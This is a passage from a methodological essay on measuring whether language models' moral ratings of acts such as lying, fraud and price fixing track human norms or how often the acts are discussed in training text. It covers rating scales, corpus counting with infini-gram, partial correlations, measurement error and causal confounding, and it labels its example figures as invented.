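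Ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. If a model gives both insurance fraud and price fixing a 9 or 10, there is little room for a difference, and chance may decide which comes out higher. The method of the 1977 survey avoids this because its scale has no upper limit. A researcher can tell the model that stealing a bicycle counts as 10 and let it give fraud 40 or 400. Paired comparisons also work, as does adding milder acts and milder cases of each act.

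Some evidence suggests that models don't use the upper end of a scale well. If a scale works, the most likely answer should move up one step at a time as comments become more hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol found that the steps between the models' answers were in no consistent order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed with one another fairly well on violence, so agreement doesn't prove that the steps are meaningful. If the same is true of wrongness ratings, the difference between a 2 and an 8 is still informative, but the difference between an 8 and a 9 for a serious fraud may not be.

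### Naming an act or describing it

The word "fraud" alone tends to suggest a larger case than "lying" does, and the size of the case can change the rating considerably. In the 1977 scores, embezzling $10 was rated 1.9 and embezzling $1,000 was rated 6.2, although both are the same offense.

They also suggest what people imagine when a question leaves out the details. Cheating on a tax return scored 4.5 with no amount given and 6.1 when the person avoided paying $10,000, so people given no amount apparently pictured a smaller sum. But the doctor's fraud scored 14.1 with no amount and 13.5 when he gained $10,000, so there people seem to have pictured at least that much. The difference between the doctor's two scores is small enough to be chance, but the word "cheats" evidently didn't suggest the same size of offense in both cases.

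An act's label can affect how people judge it even if everyone knows what the act is. Dijkstra and van Stekelenburg, in *Which Arguments are most Persuasive of the Seriousness of Cartels*, found that people had a more negative attitude to cartels when they were called "competition fraud" than when they were called by their usual name. A model that rates "competition fraud" as worse than "a cartel" is therefore affected by the label as people are.

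Labels also change in translation. The German word *Preisabsprache* literally means "price agreement", whereas "fixing" in English also suggests rigging. If a survey finds Germans more lenient than Americans about price fixing, the difference might come from the words. Farid and colleagues found that models' moral judgments can also differ between languages. So the model should answer in the language the people used, and a human norm from Britain shouldn't be the standard for a model's answers in German.

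Descriptions that leave out the labels and hold the loss constant give a fairer comparison. For example:

- The owner of a vending business falsely tells a supplier that a competitor has offered her a lower price. The supplier matches it and earns $10,000 less over the year.
- The owner of a vending business falsely tells her insurer that a flood destroyed her stock. The insurer pays her $10,000.
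- The owner of a vending business agrees with a competitor that both will raise their prices. Their customers pay $10,000 more over the year.

The descriptions still differ in who loses the money and whether anyone lies, as they should, because those differences are part of what distinguishes the acts. For price fixing, the reason prices rose may also matter. Delvasto and Acevedo (2025), in *Why do people think price fixing is unfair?*, used experimental surveys of Americans to test whether people find it more unfair when prices rise above the competitive level. A description that omitted the reason for the increase would leave each reader to guess it.

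It's worth collecting ratings of both the labels and the descriptions. If a model rates fraud as much worse than price fixing by name but rates the described cases about equally, then much of the gap between the labels came from the words themselves or from the cases the model associates with them. If people's ratings change in the same way, the model has probably learned their associations, or at least links the labels to similar cases.

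### Comparing one model with many people

A model may rate everything more harshly than people do. Sachdeva and Boudol separated this tendency from the other influences on a rating with a Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing tests and surveys. In their version, for a rater choosing between one answer and the next more hateful one:

log(P(more hateful answer) / P(less hateful answer)) = c − q − r − s

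Here c is how hateful the comment is, q is how extreme the question is, r is the rater's threshold for calling things hateful, and s is how hard it is to take that step on the scale. A rater with a low r is more likely than others to call any given comment hateful. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person. Among a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of .52), so harshness can differ between models.

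If a model were harsher than people by the same amount for every act, a researcher could ignore this and compare only the gaps between acts. But the models' harshness was uneven. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall thresholds predicted, and were generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide. Ratings of wrongdoing could have a similar problem if a model rated anything called fraud harshly and collusion fairly leniently. Subtracting its average harshness would then leave a gap between the two that reflected the label.

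Ratings also vary far more between people than between repeated answers from one model. More than 60% of the variation in the ratings that Simpson and colleagues collected came from differences between respondents, so ratings depended more on who was answering than on which of the ten crimes they were rating. On the MoralChoice scenarios with no clearly better action, seven of the 28 models still favored one action by about 80 to 20 on average. The answers from GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely, so asking several models doesn't reproduce the variety of a human population either.

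Comparing means hides disagreement within a group. Suppose half of a group rates padding an insurance claim at 2 and the other half rates it at 8, while a model always gives it a 5. The means are identical, but nobody in the group gave the model's answer. Asking the model 1,000 times wouldn't help, because that is closer to asking one person 1,000 times than to asking 1,000 people. It would make the model's average very precise without showing how much opinions vary.

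The narrow spread also distorts a common measure of difference, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a rating from the average). If people rate fraud 1 point above price fixing with a standard deviation of 3, the result is 0.33. If a model rates fraud half a point higher with a standard deviation of 0.25, the result is 2. The model's result is six times as large as people's, although its gap in points is half the size.

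It's more informative to show the whole distribution of human ratings and where the model's rating falls in it. A researcher can also compare how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen person and how often two people agree with each other, but a model can exceed the human rate just by siding with the majority. Suppose 70% of people think insurance fraud is worse than price fixing and 30% think the opposite. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always picks insurance fraud will agree with a random person 70% of the time, even if it picks insurance fraud only because the word "fraud" sounds worse.

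## Counting how often an act is discussed

To test whether a model's ratings follow discussion frequency, the researcher also needs a count of how often the training corpus mentions each act. A search tool can return a count for "price fixing" in a fraction of a second, but that count can easily be several times too high or too low.

### From an act to a number

She first lists the words used for the act. For price fixing, these might be "price fixing", "price-fixing", "cartel", "bid rigging" and "collusion". For lying, she needs "lie", "lied" and "liar" as well as "lying", and for fraud she needs words like "defraud" and "swindle". Whether "bid rigging" belongs on the list depends on what she asked the model. If she asked about shops agreeing on retail prices, rigging bids for a road contract is arguably a different act.

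A researcher should settle the list of names before looking at any ratings. Otherwise, she could keep adding and dropping names until the correlation came out as she hoped. Publishing the list lets other people check the count. *Crime related words in Spanish and English* (Prieto Curiel, Muntean and Cresci, 2018), for example, lists 392 words and hashtags.

Many of the matches will have nothing to do with the act. People lie on beds, many of the cartels in the news sell drugs, and "collusion" often refers to politics. To correct for this, she can read a random sample of the matches for each name and keep only the share that are about the act. Here is an example with invented numbers:

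| Name | Matches | Share about price fixing | Mentions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "price fixing", "price-fixing" | 400,000 | 95% | 380,000 |
| "cartel" | 3,000,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| "collusion" | 1,000,000 | 12% | 120,000 |
| "bid rigging" | 60,000 | 100% | 60,000 |

The last column adds up to 860,000. Suppose 60,000 of these are double counts, because a phrase like "a price-fixing cartel" contains two of the names. That leaves 800,000 mentions out of 4,460,000 matches, so without this step the count would have been more than five times as large.

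It's more informative to report what share of a word list's matches are relevant and, separately, what share of the relevant texts it found than to report only its accuracy. *Analyzing Crime Discourse in U.S. Metropolitan Communities on Reddit* (Sapru, 2025) searched 161,166 posts for 124 crime words and reported 91% accuracy, based on a hand check of 400 posts. But the list flagged only 4.2% of all the posts. If the 400 were a random sample, a program that flagged nothing would have been right at least 87% of the time.

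The next choice is between counting mentions and counting documents. A court ruling that uses the term "price fixing" eighty times adds eighty mentions but only one document. WordFrequency.info describes a word that appears in 1,000 texts, but only once or twice in 987 of them and many times in the other 13. The mention count can then depend largely on those 13 texts.

Copies of the same text cause a similar problem. Merrill and colleagues found that one 64-token passage from a software license appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. A standard notice about antitrust rules could inflate the count for price fixing if it were also copied many times. Counting every copy may be reasonable if the model trained on all of them, but the researcher should state whether she did so.

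She then divides the count by the size of the corpus. The phrase "University of Washington" appears 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open training corpus, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, and 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, another open corpus, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*. But DCLM-baseline has about 4.34 trillion tokens and RedPajama only about 1.39 trillion, so the phrase appears about 738 times per billion tokens in DCLM-baseline, compared with about 1,695 in RedPajama.

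The last step is to take a logarithm. Some acts are thousands of times as common in text as others, and on an ordinary scale the few most common ones would dominate any comparison. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase adds 1:

frequency = log₁₀(mentions ÷ tokens × 1,000,000,000)

This is close to the Zipf scale, which WordDisk's *Word Frequencies* defines as the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. Zero has no logarithm, so if some acts are never mentioned, a common fix is to add 1 to every count before taking logarithms.

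No published counts for lying, fraud and price fixing seem to follow all these steps, so the counts below are invented. They use a real corpus, the training text of OLMo-2-32B, which is the open model that Farid and colleagues traced. The corpus has about 4.611 trillion tokens in 3.164 billion documents.

| Step | Lying | Fraud | Price fixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches for all names | 100,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 4,460,000 |
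| Mentions after corrections | 40,000,000 | 45,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Mentions per billion tokens | 8,676 | 9,760 | 174 |
| Logarithm | 3.94 | 3.99 | 2.24 |
| Documents with a mention | 25,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Documents per million | 7,902 | 2,845 | 63 |
| Logarithm | 3.90 | 3.45 | 1.80 |

Fraud ranks first by mentions and lying ranks first by documents, so a conclusion that depended on their order would depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of what to count. Price fixing is far behind both on either measure. Sampling error has little effect on the logarithm. If the researcher read only 200 matches for "cartel", the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 14%, which would put the total for price fixing between about 680,000 and 920,000 mentions, but the logarithm would only range from 2.17 to 2.30.

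### Searching an open corpus

The search engine infini-gram makes such counts practical. As *Infini-gram* (2024) explains, it uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "he lied and she lied". The sorted list is then:

1. and she lied
2. he lied and she lied
3. lied
4. lied and she lied
5. she lied

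The two entries that start with "lied" are next to each other, as all such entries would be in a corpus of a trillion tokens. The program only has to find the first and last matching entries, by repeatedly halving the list, and count the entries from first to last. On RedPajama this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

infini-gram returns the number of matches and can also return the matching documents, which the researcher needs for her samples. She can join names with OR, or use AND to find "price fixing" near a word like "illegal". By default, the two have to be within 100 tokens of each other. If either has more than 50,000 matches, the program examines a random subset of 50,000 documents and estimates the total from those. This can produce a count of zero even for pairs that certainly occur, and the documentation gives "birds" and "oil" as an example.

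How a search tool matches text can greatly change the count. infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" doesn't count every letter a. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a more compact version, which they used to index 46 terabytes of internet text. It matches characters instead of tokens and is case-sensitive, so a search for "lying" also counts "flying" and "underlying" but misses "Lying" at the start of a sentence.

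*Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) is a searchable archive of 1.36 billion news articles from August 2016 to April 2026. It keeps duplicates, so a wire story that 300 newspapers carried can count 300 times. It also overrepresents outlets that publish machine-readable feeds. Its searches count matches in the text, and one article can contain several. To get the number of articles, a researcher has to go through all the matches and merge those from the same article.

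These tools count over a whole corpus. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that counts within the sequences of text on which a model trained, up to any point in training. This can lower counts of two terms appearing together, because training often splits a long document into several sequences, and the two terms may end up in different ones. Counts by sequence were only about 6% lower than counts by document.

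*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. Farid and colleagues used it to search for copied moral reasoning, and only about 3% of the text in more than 26,000 answers overlapped with the training text. This overlap doesn't measure how often an act is discussed.

### Search results, search interest and book counts

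A web search engine's result count is a poor substitute for a corpus count. It's a rough estimate, it can include pages that contain related words but not the phrase, and it reflects the current web rather than the text collected earlier to train the model.

Search-interest data, such as Google Trends, measures what people look up. Someone who searches for "insurance fraud" may have just been a victim of it or may be writing an essay, but the search itself adds no text to a training corpus. Rieckmann and Schanze (2015) concluded in *Perceptions of Personal Security in Social Media and Search Engines* that data from search engines and social media could help measure how much crime Germans perceive, but not how much crime there is.

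Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often a phrase appears in scanned books. Copyright restrictions kept Google from releasing the books' full text with the counts (American Scientist, 2011), so a researcher can't read the matches to check how often "lying" means telling lies rather than lying down. Google says the charts can also change when it releases a new dataset, improves its text recognition or adds books. *Natural Language Corpus Data* (Norvig, 2009) provides counts from a trillion words of web text, which is closer to what models train on. But these counts also come without context, and they cover only the most frequent words and word pairs, so a term like "bid rigging" might be missing.

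### Named, condemned, described or committed

The word "frequency" can refer to at least four different quantities, and a search for an act's names measures only one of them.

| Quantity | Example for price fixing |
| --- | --- |
| How often text names the act | "The course covers mergers and price fixing." |
| How often text condemns it | "Price fixing is theft from every shopper." |
| How often text describes it without its name | "Over lunch, the two owners agreed to charge $3." |
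| How often people commit it | Two shops agree on a price and nobody finds out. |

If ratings depend on the tone of the surrounding text, the number of condemnations matters more than the number of mentions. Searching for the act's name near words like "wrong" is a crude way to count condemnations, since it would include "there is nothing wrong with price fixing". Having people read a sample is better. If 300 of 400 random mentions condemn the act, then about 75% of all mentions do, give or take about 4 percentage points, so 800,000 mentions contain roughly 600,000 condemnations. A language model could sort far more mentions, but its associations with the word "cartel", which the researcher is trying to test, might affect how it sorted them.

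Descriptions of an act that don't name it are the hardest to count. *OLMoTrace* relies on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables in computer code had been renamed, the tool could still find the source of very short pieces, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but did much worse than a rival on pieces longer than 15 tokens. A search for "price fixing" likewise can't find the story of the two owners at lunch. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search engine for inexact matches in corpora of this size. It should help find variants of a phrase, but would probably still miss a story told in entirely different words.

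This problem probably affects lying more than the other two acts. Many novels have characters who say they were at the office when they weren't, often without anyone using the word "lie". The count for lying may therefore be too low by a much larger factor than the count for price fixing, which people usually discuss by name. Some acts have no name, such as a hearing-aid fitter secretly turning down customers' devices, and no list of search terms would reliably find passages about them.

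How often people commit a secret act is usually unknown. Good Jobs First lists more than 2,000 price-fixing cases since 2000, with over $99 billion in penalties. The list includes only cases in which a company paid a fine or reached a settlement, so it leaves out cartels that nobody discovered.

### Crime in the news

How often a crime is discussed is not a reliable guide to how often people commit it, because writers cover some crimes much more than others. *Assigning Punishment* (2022) cites a 2001 study of the *Los Angeles Times*, which found that the newspaper covered 80% of murders but only 2% of physical and sexual assaults, making a murder 40 times as likely to be covered. *Predicting Crime Story Salience* (2007) found no consistent trends in crime coverage between cities with different crime rates.

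Price fixing seems to be one of the neglected crimes. *Newspaper Coverage of Corporate Price-Fixing* (Evans and Lundman, 1983) concluded that newspapers did not cover such corporate crimes often or prominently, or present them as crimes. Evans and Lundman thought this was one reason these offenses lack the "brimstone smell" of burglary. Coverage may have changed in the more than forty years since. Mangani and Ramazanova's *The media coverage of antitrust enforcement* examined Italian cases that ended between 1994 and 2019 and found that the leading newspapers covered the conclusion of a case more than its earlier stages. A reader, or a model, would then learn more about how cases ended than about how they began.

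Social media posts also misrepresent how often crimes occur. In *Crime and its fear in social media*, Prieto Curiel, Cresci and colleagues (2020) collected tweets from 18 Spanish-speaking countries over 70 days. About 15 in every 1,000 concerned crime or the fear of it, with a strong bias toward violent and sexual crimes, and the tweets were not highly correlated with actual crime. Sapru found a similar mismatch on Reddit. The Birmingham, Alabama, area had the highest violent crime rate in the data, but only 2.5% of posts in its community were about crime, compared with 18.2% for the Seattle area.

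People may even write less about a crime because it is common. Russell Webster summarizes a study of tweets which found that, within high-crime areas, relevant tweets were less frequent where burglary and car theft were more common. The researchers speculated that people there find such crimes unremarkable. If this is right, everyday lies, which are among the least remarkable acts, should be greatly underrepresented in text.

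A correlation between ratings and discussion frequency would not show that a model rates acts that happen often differently from acts that happen rarely. If reporters choose which crimes to cover partly by how grave they are, the counts will also partly reflect gravity, which makes any correlation harder to interpret.

### When the training data is closed

Companies don't release the training corpora of the best-known models, so outside researchers have to count how often an act is mentioned in open corpora instead. If lying, fraud and price fixing rank in the same order by frequency in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and a recent web crawl, the order is probably similar in a closed corpus that draws on the same public web. But researchers can't check how a company filtered its text or what its private and synthetic data contain.

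Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate the counts from the model itself. They used facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", in which Miles Davis is the subject and the trumpet is the object. For some types of fact, one simple formula gets from the model's internal list of numbers for the subject, s, to its list for the object, o:

o ≈ Ws + b

The formula multiplies s by W, a table of numbers, and adds b, a fixed list of numbers. The researchers worked out W and b from eight examples of each type of fact. They then tested whether the formula led to the same answer as the full model, and whether they could use it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would output that he played the guitar.

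The formula worked better for facts whose subject and object often appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, the success of the edits correlated at .82 with the number of joint appearances. So the researchers trained a second program to estimate how often the object appeared in the training text from how well the formula worked, and tested it on types of fact that it had not been trained on.

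Its estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true count about 70% of the time. The model's confidence in its answers, on its own, was hardly better than guessing the average. Merullo and colleagues then fitted the program on one model and applied it to another with a different corpus:

| Share of estimates within a factor of 10 | OLMo to GPT-J | GPT-J to OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using the formula's performance | 65% | 49% |
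| Using the model's confidence and accuracy | 42% | 41% |
| Guessing the average | 31% | 41% |

The improvement is clear in one direction and small in the other. The accuracy of individual estimates varied widely. The program estimated 59 appearances for Caroline Bright, Will Smith's mother, who actually appeared 48 times. For Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 from the fact about Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact about Prince Harry's.

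The program was barely better than guessing the average at estimating how often a subject and object appear together. This is a problem for research on moral ratings, because one such count is how often a corpus mentions price fixing along with a judgment of it.

A margin of error of a factor of 10 is also too wide for these acts. It amounts to 1 point on the logarithmic scale, so in the invented example lying (3.94) could come out as low as 2.94 and price fixing (2.24) as high as 3.24. Both estimates would count as accurate, but they would put the acts in the wrong order. The method also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which rules out models like Claude. Merullo and colleagues used only factual relations, so nobody knows whether the method would work for something like the wrongness of fraud.

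For now, it is better to study an open model such as OLMo 2, because a researcher can collect its ratings and count how often each act is mentioned in the text it was trained on.

### Post-training text

Post-training text is almost never available to count, even for models whose weights are public. OLMo 2 is again an exception. According to *OLMoTrace*, the 32-billion-parameter version had 1.6 billion tokens of post-training text and 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, so post-training would hardly affect a combined count. If price fixing were mentioned 800,000 times in the pretraining text and 800 times in the post-training text, adding the 800 would increase the total by only 0.1%, even though mentions are nearly three times as frequent per token in the post-training text. It is better to report the two counts separately.

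Even a separate count can mislead, because part of OLMo 2's post-training data consists of pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. A sentence that excuses price fixing adds one mention in either answer, but its effect on the model should be roughly opposite if it is in the rejected answer rather than the preferred one. The researcher therefore also has to count mentions in preferred and rejected answers separately.

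## What a correlation can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher has a model's ratings of 30 acts, human norms for the same acts in the same wording, and counts of how often the training corpus mentions each one. Call the model's rating M, the human norm H and the logarithm of discussion frequency F. In an invented but plausible case, the correlations are:

- r(M,H) = .70
- r(M,F) = .60
- r(H,F) = .60

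The model's ratings rise with both the human norms and the frequency of discussion. But those two also rise together, so either link could be a by-product of the other. A partial correlation helps to separate them. To find the link between M and F with H held fixed, she fits a straight line that predicts M from H and notes how far each act lies above or below it. She does the same for F, then correlates the two sets of leftovers. The result is positive if acts that people discuss more than their human norm would predict also get harsher ratings than their human norm would predict. A formula gives the same answer directly:

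r(M,F | H) = [r(M,F) − r(M,H) × r(H,F)] / √[(1 − r(M,H)²) × (1 − r(H,F)²)]

The numerator is .60 − .70 × .60 = .18 and the denominator is √(.51 × .64) = .57, so the partial correlation between M and F with H held fixed is .32. Swapping H and F gives a partial correlation of .34/.64 = .53 between M and H with F held fixed.

Even if she collected the ratings and counts carefully, both correlations can be misleading. They are not enough to conclude that the model follows moral considerations and, to a lesser extent, how often acts are discussed.

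### Noise in the human norms

Holding H fixed fully removes its effect only if H is measured without error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at .49. Holding the recorded temperature fixed reduced this to −.02, as it should. When they instead used people's rough ratings of how hot it felt, the partial correlation was still .33. The ratings captured only part of the effect of temperature, and the rest looked like a link between ice cream and drowning.

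Human norms can fail in the same way. Their reliability is the share of the variation in the measured norms that is real and not noise. To correct for it, she divides each correlation that involves H by the square root of the reliability. If this is .80, r(M,H) becomes .70/√.80 = .78 and r(H,F) becomes .60/√.80 = .67. The formula then gives about .16, half the original figure. Other reliabilities would give:

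| Reliability of H | Link between M and F with H held fixed |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | .32 |
| .90 | .26 |
| .80 | .16 |
| .70 | .00 |
| .60 | −.37 |

So a moderate amount of noise could account for the entire link between the ratings and how often acts are discussed, and correcting for that noise with a poor estimate of reliability could even give the link the wrong sign.

Averaging more people's ratings makes the average more reliable. If one person's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r). With r = .40, six people are enough for a reliability of .80, and fifty give .97. But adding raters won't help if they come from the wrong population. For example, a precise average of Americans' opinions in 1977 may still be a poor measure of the opinions in a recent corpus.

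Noisy norms tend to favor the frequency view, but noise in the counts (F) tends to favor the moral-considerations view. If the counts have a reliability of .80, correcting for the noise lowers the human link from .53 to .45.

Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that when only the control is measured with error, the false link always grows as the control gets less reliable. Westfall and Yarkoni had seemed to show that a moderately reliable control could be worse than a very unreliable one. Zoh and colleagues traced this result to Westfall and Yarkoni's assumption that both predictors were equally unreliable.

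A bigger sample makes false positives more common, because the test gets better at detecting the link that the noise created. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test would report a link that doesn't exist. The rate should be 5%. With 30 observations, correlations of .6 and a reliability of .8, it was 7%. With 30,000 observations and correlations of .2, it was 25%, and at a reliability of .4 it was 76%. For a list of 30 acts, false positives from noise are a fairly small problem, and the bigger problem is that so few acts can't show much.

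### Why three acts are not enough

The usual way to find the uncertainty in a partial correlation is to convert it to a quantity whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − k − 3)

Here n is the number of acts and k is the number of variables held fixed. For r = .32, z is about .33. With 30 acts and one control, the standard error is 1/√26 = .196. The 95% interval for z is .33 ± 1.96 × .196, which converts back to correlations from about −.06 to .61. The data are therefore compatible with both no frequency link and a strong one. If the true partial correlation were .32, she would need about 78 acts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

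Repeating the questions makes M more precise but doesn't increase the number of acts. Splitting fraud into tax fraud, mail fraud and wire fraud doesn't add three independent acts either, because whatever affects the rating of one probably affects the others.

With only lying, fraud and price fixing, the test is useless because the partial correlation is always 1 or −1, whatever the data. After a straight line is fitted to three points, the residuals can form only one pattern, apart from their size and sign, so the two sets of residuals must be perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. Comparing rankings also provides almost no evidence. Three acts have six possible orders, so an irrelevant quantity, such as the number of letters in the act's name, has a one in three chance of ranking them in the same order as the model or the exact reverse.

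### What causes what

A correlation too strong to be chance can still be misleading. In 1978, Lichtenstein et al. compared how many people die of each of 41 causes, how many deaths from each cause a local newspaper reported, and how many deaths people estimated. For one group of participants, the estimates correlated .89 with the true numbers and .56 with the newspaper's, and the newspaper's correlated .33 with the true numbers. The partial correlation between estimates and coverage, holding the true numbers fixed, is .62, with a 95% interval from .38 to .78. Many people took the study as proof that the news distorts our sense of risk.

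Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the data along with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media overrepresented dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes. But people reliably overestimated deaths from these causes only in the original study. His further analyses suggest that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on the media. A language model has no acquaintances, so text could well influence its judgments more than it influences ours. Still, the case shows how easily a single list of items can suggest a cause that later studies don't support.

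For wrongness ratings, the possible causes form a tangle:

| Cause | Effect | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seriousness of the act | Discussion | People write more about grave acts |
| Seriousness | Human norm | People react to harm and deceit |
| Seriousness | Model's rating | Text describes the harm, and the model learns from it |
| Discussion | Human norm | People learn what others condemn, or get used to it |
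| Discussion | Model's rating | The model picks up associations from repeated mentions |
| Human norm | Model's rating | Crowd workers reward answers they agree with |

The first of these may be weak for financial wrongs. MediaSmarts' *Crime news norms and practices* mentions that a 21-second video of a shoplifter was the subject of 309 pieces in a month, while a $4.5 million wage-theft settlement with Walgreens got almost no general news coverage.

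Experiments suggest that how often people encounter a description of wrongdoing affects how they judge it. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found that people judged a transgression less severely after repeatedly reading the same description of it. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* reports the same effect outside the laboratory. Researchers sent 607 Americans text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, the participants rated those acts as less unethical than ones they hadn't seen. Reading one headline many times is different from living in a society that often discusses fraud, so general discussion could still make the human norm either more or less severe.

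Whether she should hold F fixed depends on which of these causes are at work. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains the choice using diagrams of causes and effects. Suppose a popular television series gets everyone talking about identity theft, and both people and models come to rate the crime more harshly, although it does no more harm than before. Discussion is then a common cause of M and H, called a confounder, and holding it fixed removes a misleading link between them.

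But suppose a new kind of pension fraud ruins thousands of people, newspapers cover it at length, and the model learns from the coverage what happened to the victims. Discussion is then a mediator, a step between the harm and the model's rating. Holding the amount of discussion fixed removes part of the moral signal, a problem Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. The figure of .53 would understate how far the model follows moral considerations.

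She can't tell from the three correlations which explanation is true. As Zoh and colleagues point out, the same correlations and statistical test fit a confounder and a mediator equally well. Reading a sample of the mentions would help more. If most describe what happened to victims, the mediator explanation is more plausible than if they mainly repeat the act's name.

Holding H fixed has similar problems. It helps to the extent that H is a proxy for seriousness, which affects both how often acts are discussed and how they are rated. But if discussion changes public opinion, and crowd workers then reward the model for sharing that opinion, holding H fixed removes part of the effect of discussion, so .32 is too low.

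H may also be a collider, a common effect of two other things, in this case seriousness and discussion. Holding a collider fixed can create a link between its causes that wasn't there before. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of babies with low birth weight, among whom those of smokers were less likely to die than those of non-smokers. If the mother didn't smoke, something else made the baby small, and that may have been more dangerous than smoking, so the difference doesn't show that smoking protects babies.

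Suppose people rate two acts equally wrong but discuss one far more. If discussion makes people harsher, the much-discussed act is probably less serious, because discussion accounts for some of its rating. A model that followed only seriousness would rate that act lower, which would look like a negative effect of frequency. If discussion makes people more lenient, as in Effron's experiments, the false effect would be positive.

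### Harsher ratings or more accurate ones

Frequency could shift a model's ratings up or down, or it could bring them closer to the human norm, much as it made answers to arithmetic and trivia questions more accurate. Each effect has its own regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others:

M = a + b × H + c × F + error

|M − H| = a + d × F + error

In the first equation, c measures the shift. When each quantity is measured in standard deviations, the invented case gives b = .53 and c = .28. If the standard deviation is 2 points for the ratings and 0.8 for F, ten times as much discussion goes with a rating .28 × 2/0.8 = 0.7 points higher for the same human norm. In the second equation, d measures how accuracy changes with discussion, and a negative d means that the gap shrinks as discussion increases.

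| Result | View it would support |
| --- | --- |
| c clearly positive | Frequent condemnation makes an act look worse |
| c clearly negative | Frequent mention makes an act look ordinary |
| c close to 0 with a narrow interval, b large | Ratings follow moral considerations |
| d clearly negative | The model has poor knowledge of rare acts |

A negative d is no objection to the moral-considerations view, and a large b could also come from post-training that rewarded popular answers.

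If all the acts are serious, a model that has learned too little about rare acts can seem to have ratings shifted by discussion. Suppose people rate two acts at 7, and the model rates the much-discussed one at 7 and the rare one at 5. Discussion may have raised the first rating, or the model may have learned too little about the rare act and rated it closer to the middle of the scale. Milder acts can distinguish these explanations. If people rate two acts at 3, a shift would make the model rate the rare act lower than the much-discussed one, whereas too little learning would make it rate the rare act higher. To test this across the whole list, she can add an H × F term to the first equation. A positive coefficient would mean that the model's ratings rise more steeply with the human norm for acts that people discuss more.

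The gap between M and H also depends on how the model uses the scale. Schröder and colleagues published average ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, from people and from GPT-4o mini for the 30 scenarios they took from earlier work. The model rated all 14 bad acts between −3.47 and −4, while people's averages ran from −1.96 to −3.49. The gap was 1.62 points for whipping an escaped pony but only 0.51 for shaking a baby until it nearly died, because people also rated the worst acts near the end of the scale. If grave acts are discussed more, the gap will shrink as F rises for this reason alone. She should therefore hold H fixed in the second equation as well, or first put the model's ratings on the same scale as people's.

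The relationship between frequency and ratings may also not be linear. In the models that Merullo and colleagues studied, simple internal formulas for a type of fact became reliable once its subjects and objects appeared together about 1,000 to 4,000 times on average in the training data, depending on the model. If moral knowledge has a similar threshold, frequency might matter a lot for obscure acts but hardly at all for lying, fraud and price fixing, which probably appear far more often than that.

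### Other things to hold fixed

At least four other quantities could produce a link between ratings and frequency:

| Confound | How it could mislead | Problem with holding it fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegality | Court cases generate text, and a crime may seem worse than a legal act | Lawmakers often ban acts because they do harm |
| Emotional tone of the name | A harsh word may attract both attention and high ratings | The wording view predicts an effect of tone |
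| Familiarity | People and models may judge known acts more confidently | It is almost the same thing as discussion frequency |
| Typical size of the case | Large cases get more coverage and higher ratings | Part of the size is real harm |

The last is best handled in the question, by stating the same loss for every act. The others can go into the regression, but each needs a causal justification. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* points out that unsuitable controls can leave an estimate more biased than no controls, so researchers should propose and defend a causal structure first. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* likewise advises against controlling for mediators and colliders. Tone, for example, may be a mediator. If the link between frequency and ratings disappears when the researcher holds tone fixed, discussion may have affected the ratings by giving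 the act's name a bad tone, which would support the wording view.

Extra controls also make the estimate less precise. Adding these four to H would widen the interval around .32, so that it ran from −.09 to .63. She should report the results with and without each control, since a link that depends on one particular choice of controls is weak evidence.

### Choosing the acts

If a list runs from murder to jaywalking, the model's ratings will almost certainly correlate highly with people's. Ratings that only put violence above traffic offenses would do well. Lichtenstein et al. warned that high correlations over a range as wide as theirs "do not indicate substantial accuracy". The most common cause of death in their data killed over 800,000 times as many people as the rarest. People's estimates of the death tolls correlated at about .9 with the true figures, yet they thought accidents killed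 about as many people as disease, when disease killed 15 times as many.

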